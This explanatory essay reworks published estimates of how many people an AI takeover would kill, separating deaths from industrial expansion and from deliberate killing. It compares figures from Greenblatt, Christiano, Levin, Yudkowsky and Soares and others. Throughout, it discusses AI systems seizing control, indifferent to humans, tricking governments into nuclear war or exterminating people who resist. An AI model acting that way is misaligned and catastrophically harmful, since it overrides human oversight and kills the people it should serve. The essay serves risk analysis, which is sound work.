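Most published estimates of how many people an AI takeover would kill combine incidental deaths with deliberate killing. Greenblatt's Redwood Research essay gives a separate figure for each cause, so readers can recalculate the total without deliberate killing. Greenblatt calls the essay low-effort notes on a very speculative topic, and its figures are personal guesses. Recalculating the total doesn't make these guesses more reliable, but it shows which ones affect the total most.

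### Greenblatt's estimate, cause by cause

Greenblatt first considers deaths from industrial expansion. The essay gives an 85% chance that AI systems care at least slightly about people, and a 20% chance that such care fails to protect them, for instance because the systems are impatient or racing each other. Care would then be enough in 85% × 80%, or 68%, of takeovers. To allow for a 30% chance that the systems care enough to give up over a thousandth of their resources, Greenblatt lowers the chance of failure from 20% to 15%, which raises the 68% to 72%. Allowing for AI systems that might not want to expand quickly raises the figure to about 75%. In the other 25% of takeovers, expansion kills a high fraction of people, and in 15% it kills everyone.

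Expected deaths are the average share of people who die across possible takeovers, weighted by probability. Extinction from industrial expansion adds 15 percentage points to this average. Greenblatt adds about 7 points for takeovers in which expansion kills most people but not everyone, and another 7 for those in which it kills a smaller share. The total is about 30%.

| Cause of death | High fraction die | Extinction | Expected deaths |
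|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 25% | 15% | 30% |
| AI systems want to kill people | 8% | 4% | Not given |
| The takeover itself, if expansion does not cause extinction | Not given | 5% | 25% |
| All causes | Not given | 25% | 50% |

The total is not the sum of the rows, because the same people could die from more than one cause. If the causes are independent, humanity's chance of surviving all three is 0.85 × 0.96 × 0.95, or about 78%, which leaves a 22% chance of extinction. Greenblatt rounds this to about 25%. In the remaining 75% of takeovers, an average of 35% of people die, which adds about 26 percentage points and brings expected deaths to roughly 50% of people.

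Greenblatt considers it unlikely that an AI would want to kill people because of strange preferences it formed about them in training, or to carry out a threat. The figure for the takeover itself is more controversial. One commenter thought it too low because an AI could trick governments into a nuclear war and rebuild with the remaining robots. Greenblatt replied that a large nuclear exchange would probably kill less than a quarter of humanity.

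### Leaving out deliberate killing

If "ignores people" is read broadly enough to include AI systems that care slightly about people, only the first row of the table applies. Expected deaths fall from about 50% to 30%, and the chance of extinction falls from 25% to 15%.

This subtraction is only approximate, because Greenblatt's categories don't quite match the distinction between incidental and deliberate deaths. The industrial category includes killing people who mildly get in the way, and some of those killings could be deliberate, for instance if machines shot people who kept cutting their cables. Greenblatt doesn't say how many, so nobody can subtract them. The takeover category could also contain some incidental deaths, for example from power cuts meant to disable an army.

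The subtraction also ignores that AI systems that never kill deliberately are probably more likely than others to care about people. Suppose that 20% of the systems that care slightly would kill many people deliberately during a takeover, compared with 50% of the indifferent ones. If a takeover happened without deliberate killing, the chance that the AI cared would rise from 85% to 90%. If indifferent systems kill everyone and the others leave survivors, the chance of extinction would fall from 15% to about 10%.

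Greenblatt expects everyone to die on the strict reading, which rules out even slight care. People might survive if the systems never expanded much, but Greenblatt thinks this possibility makes little difference because other activities could kill people too.

Greenblatt's estimate of the chance of extinction therefore falls from 25% to 15% if "AI ignores people" is read broadly, but rises to nearly 100% if it is read strictly.

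### The same calculation with other inputs

The 85% chance of slight care is the least certain of Greenblatt's inputs, and readers of the essay disputed it more than any other. Its effect on the result follows from a simple formula:

P(most people die) = 1 − c × (1 − f)

- c is the chance that AI systems care slightly about people.
- f is the chance that their care is not enough to protect people from the expansion.

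With Greenblatt's inputs of 85% and 15%, the formula gives 28%, a little above the essay's 25%, because the formula leaves out AI systems that aren't trying to expand quickly.

Estimating the chance of extinction requires a further assumption. Greenblatt's 15% chance of extinction from expansion equals the 15% chance that AI systems do not care about people. The simplest way to reproduce it is to assume that systems that do not care kill everyone, while systems that care too little leave some survivors. Greenblatt's expected deaths then imply that about 70% of people die if the systems care too little, and about 9% if they care enough.

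The table is an illustration, not a forecast. It leaves out deliberate killing, keeps f at 15%, and changes only the chance of slight care.

| Chance of slight care | Most people die | Extinction | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 10% | 92% | 90% | 92% |
| 50% | 58% | 50% | 59% |
| 85% | 28% | 15% | 30% |
| 95% | 19% | 5% | 22% |

The 10% row is close to the view of the commenter on Redwood Research's site who gives slight care no more than a 10 to 15% chance. Another commenter, on the essay's LessWrong discussion, thinks kindness has at most a 25% chance of saving people and doubts that trade would do much more. Distant civilisations might bid for different things, and some might prefer that people be kept in storage rather than live their lives. Greenblatt replied that it would be surprising if the highest bidder wanted something as bad for people as death.

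Greenblatt became somewhat more pessimistic in the same exchange. The revised estimate was a 35% chance that AI systems care enough about people for their own sake to spend a ten-billionth of their resources on them. Greenblatt also estimated a 75% chance that trade would provide a similar motive, if the systems take such trades seriously and nobody offers more for a different outcome. If the two motives were independent, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.65 × 0.25, or 84%, almost the same as before.

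Greenblatt accepts that AI kindness and protection through trade are correlated. If kindness is rare among intelligent minds, fewer AI systems will be kind and fewer aliens will trade to save anyone. If AI systems cared about people only where trade would also protect them, the combined chance would be just 75%.

Greenblatt also raised the chance that industrial expansion kills more than half of humanity to about 35% and put the chance of something close to extinction at about 25%. Much of the change comes from uncertainty about what counts as extinction. If the 25% covers only expansion, adding the essay's figures for deliberate killing brings the total to about 32%.

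Deliberate killing adds less to the chance of extinction when AI systems are unlikely to care even slightly about people. If the chance that they care slightly is 85%, including deliberate killing raises the chance of extinction from 15% to 22%. If it is 10%, the chance of extinction rises only from 90% to 91%.

### What other estimates assume

Other researchers' figures are hard to compare with Greenblatt's because they are often based on different conditions. In a 2023 comment under *But why would the AI kill us?*, Christiano wrote that a takeover is reasonably likely to kill billions of people, with a probability nearer 50% than 99%. Like Greenblatt's figures, this one is conditional on a takeover, but it isn't a probability of extinction, since two billion deaths would leave about three-quarters of humanity alive.

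Christiano doesn't divide the 50% among causes, but he ranks complete indifference as the least likely of four. If the four causes never overlapped, indifference would account for less than a quarter of the 50%, or under 12.5 percentage points. The broad reading would include more of the 50%, because AI systems that seized farmland to win a war against each other would kill people incidentally.

Most of Christiano's newer figures are for the chance of a takeover, not what happens afterwards. He put the risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three in *personal statement on joining the openai board* (2026). Two months later, he thought the risk over the next year was closer to 10% than 1%, according to thezvi's *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026).

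In his November lectures, which appear in Christiano and Wiblin's *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026), he describes takeover as something like a coin flip if developers build AI as fast and as easily as they can. He thinks it reasonably likely that many people would die during the transition, or soon afterwards if the environment became uninhabitable. His 50% estimate from 2023 was for something different, the chance that billions of people would die if a takeover happened. If he still held that view, building AI this way would carry about a 25% chance of a takeover that killed billions.

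Greenblatt also gave figures in 2023, under the same post as Christiano. Greenblatt estimated a 50% chance that a takeover kills more than 99% of people, and a two-thirds chance that everyone dies in that case. A takeover would therefore have a 33% chance of causing extinction. A note added later lowered the estimates to 40% for the death of more than half of humanity and 20% for the death of more than 99%. Greenblatt's estimates have moved both up and down.

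Levin's figures differ from Greenblatt's more than they appear to. Levin estimates a 29% chance that superintelligence kills everyone or leaves only a tiny fraction of humanity alive in zoo-like conditions, an 8% chance that it kills between 1% and 99% of people, and a 63% chance that it kills less than 1%. Levin also puts expected deaths given takeover at about 89% of humanity, but the three probabilities imply only about 33%, assuming the 8% outcome kills half of humanity on average.

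The figures are consistent if nearly all of the 63% represents futures without a takeover. The chance of takeover would then be 37%, and dividing 33 by 37 gives 89%. On this interpretation, 78% of takeovers lead to extinction or near-extinction, about three times Greenblatt's 25%. Levin expects people to resist and the AI to exterminate them, so most of these deaths would be deliberate killings.

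In the December 2025 forum poll, Denkenberger gave a 15% chance that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most of what people can, is followed by mass loss of life, and a 60% chance that it is followed by people losing power without mass loss of life. If people lose power in both outcomes, about a fifth of takeovers (15 out of 75) lead to mass loss of life. That share could be lower, because Denkenberger also worries about failed takeovers that kill many people, and these may account for part of the 15%.

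In a forum discussion, the philosopher William MacAskill estimated that if AI disempowers humanity, the chance that humanity survives beyond 2100 is above 50%, and perhaps 80% or more. In his view, only a small fraction of AI systems would need to care about people for humanity to survive.

Yudkowsky and Soares expect almost certain death if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like present methods. Their estimate doesn't assume a takeover, so it also includes the chance that people keep control, which they consider tiny. Soares isn't highly confident that humanity gets no future at all. He allows that it might get a spare asteroid turned into a computer, or a place in an alien zoo. But he thinks any plausible way for humanity to continue would first involve something he would count as death.

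| Researcher | Estimate | Assumes | Rough equivalent given takeover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt, essay | Extinction, 25% | Takeover | 25% |
| Greenblatt, 2023 figures as edited | Over 99% die, 20% | Takeover | 20% |
| Christiano, 2023 | Billions die, about 50% | Takeover | About 50% |
| Levin, 2026 | Extinction or a tiny remnant, 29% | No takeover assumed | 78% |
| Denkenberger, 2025 | Mass loss of life, 15% | AGI | 20% |
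| MacAskill | Extinction by 2100, under 50% and perhaps under 20% | AI disempowers people | The same |
| Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025 | Everyone dies, almost certain | Superintelligence | Almost certain |

The estimates in the last column share the same condition but measure different outcomes. Only Greenblatt's essay gives enough detail to recalculate its estimate without deliberate killing. Yudkowsky and Soares's estimate would hardly change, because they expect an AI to use up the Earth even if it has no wish to kill anyone. Levin's could fall a lot, because it relies heavily on deliberate extermination.

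### Where the researchers disagree

The next table changes one assumption at a time to show which disagreements affect the total most. It starts from slight care at 85% and, like the last calculation, excludes deliberate killing. The changes are illustrative and are not equally large or plausible, so the table is only a rough guide to how much each step matters.

| Change | Most people die | Extinction | Expected deaths |
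|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28% | 15% | 30% |
| The chance of slight care is 10% | 92% | 90% | 92% |
| Slight care is not enough half the time | 58% | 15% | 49% |
| Half of takeovers never lead to dangerous expansion | 14% | 8% | 15% |
| Everyone dies whenever slight care is not enough | 28% | 28% | 34% |
| Refuges save a few people from one indifferent AI in ten | 28% | 14% | 30% |

The estimates differ widely, and by far the largest reason is disagreement over whether slight care from AI systems would keep people alive. Christiano, Greenblatt, Denkenberger and MacAskill think AI systems could easily have some reason to keep people alive, while Yudkowsky and Soares expect that any traces of care would still leave people dead or changed beyond recognition. Part of the disagreement is about definitions.

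One of Greenblatt's critics compares the AI to a shopper who values peaches at $5 and apples at five cents. The shopper likes apples but never buys any, because a peach is always better value. An AI might likewise prefer a world with people to the same world without them, yet always find a better use for the resources. Greenblatt doesn't count this as slight care, because slight care requires the AI to give something up. Someone who does count it should give a higher chance of slight care, but also a higher chance that it isn't enough, so the chance that most people die stays the same.

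Researchers also disagree about what counts as staying alive. The LessWrong commenter who doubts that trade would help suspects that an AI would scan people's brains and keep the copies, perhaps without asking, because copies would be easier to trade and the AI could build new bodies later. Greenblatt counts scanning people against their will as death unless they would accept it on reflection, but says this barely changes the estimate because keeping people physically alive takes few extra resources. The definition matters much more to someone who thinks brain scans are the most likely form of rescue.

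Competition has the next largest effect on how many people die, because it can make an AI system's slight care for people insufficient to keep them alive. Christiano worries about competition much more than Soares does, even though Soares's estimate of human deaths is far higher.

If the AI is indifferent, the speed of growth in energy use has a limited effect on the estimate. Greenblatt counts extinction within 300 years of a takeover. Energy use would double ten times in that period if it grew by about 2.3% a year, and twelve times at about 2.8%. Faster growth would kill people sooner, but even at these fairly ordinary rates, energy use could reach deadly levels within the 300 years. Growth would have to stop or move into space to change the estimate much.

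The speed of expansion matters more if AI systems care about people, because fast expansion gives the systems less time to act and slow expansion makes any pause last longer.

The share of takeovers that end in partial die-offs affects the chance of extinction more than it affects expected deaths. If everyone died whenever slight care was not enough, the chance of extinction would nearly double, from 15% to 28%, but expected deaths would rise only from 30% to 34%. If slight care also failed half the time, the chance of extinction would rise to 58%. Levin would accept the first assumption more readily than Greenblatt would, because Levin doubts that a catastrophe could kill billions without killing everyone.

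Greenblatt's expected deaths are an average across possible takeovers. If a third of takeovers killed everyone and the rest killed nobody, expected deaths would be about 33%, even though no takeover killed a third of humanity. A commenter on MacAskill's forum discussion also found a death rate of about 35% implausible, and thought a takeover would kill either under 5% or over 95% of people. Evidence that partial die-offs are rare doesn't count against an average near 35%.

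Refuges change the total least. If they kept a few people alive in one in ten of the cases where an indifferent AI would otherwise kill everyone, extinction would become slightly less likely, but almost everyone would still die in those cases. The effect would be larger for someone certain that AI systems would be indifferent, whose estimate of the chance of extinction would fall from 100% to 90%.

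### Why surveys can't settle the question

Public estimates often leave unclear which outcome they cover. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) lists 99.99% from the safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy, about 20% from Elon Musk, 10 to 20% from the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, and 10 to 25% from Amodei, whose figure is for any "catastrophic outcome". Hinton told CNN that people who give such figures are making wild guesses.

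News coverage can also confuse extinction with the death of most people. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) presents Christiano's September statement as support for an extinction warning, but he had said only that most people could die, which might still leave billions alive.

A survey of specialists from February 2026 has the same problem. The organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a meeting about threats to humanity's survival, asked attendees for the probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". Among the 59 who agreed to share their answers, the median was 25% and the mean was 34%. Answers ranged from 5% to 95%.

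Two respondents could both answer 25% even if one expected people to live comfortably under AI rule and the other expected everyone to die. One attendee put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment. Others disagreed about what disempowerment meant. One wouldn't count a future in which human preferences still had a major influence, even if people as they exist today were gone.

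The question also covered causes other than AI. One attendee thought extinction would be difficult to cause and put most of their probability on indirect effects of technology, such as a nuclear war after civilisation collapsed. A respondent might give a low answer because they expect people to keep control of AI, or a high one because of dangers unrelated to an AI takeover. The organisers caution that people who attend such a meeting probably take these risks more seriously than most.

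Even if every attendee had meant AI takeover, the median would fit very different views of what happens afterward. If the chance of takeover is 25%, Greenblatt's 25% chance of extinction after takeover gives an overall chance of about 6%, and the 78% implied by Levin's numbers gives about 20%. Without deliberate killing, Greenblatt's estimate is 15%, which gives an overall chance of about 4%, while complete indifference to people gives nearly 25%.

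A more useful survey would ask respondents to estimate the chance of a takeover, then the chances of mass death and extinction if one happened. It would also have to ask how likely the AI was to care about people at all, because respondents who agreed on everything else could still reach opposite conclusions about an AI that ignored people.
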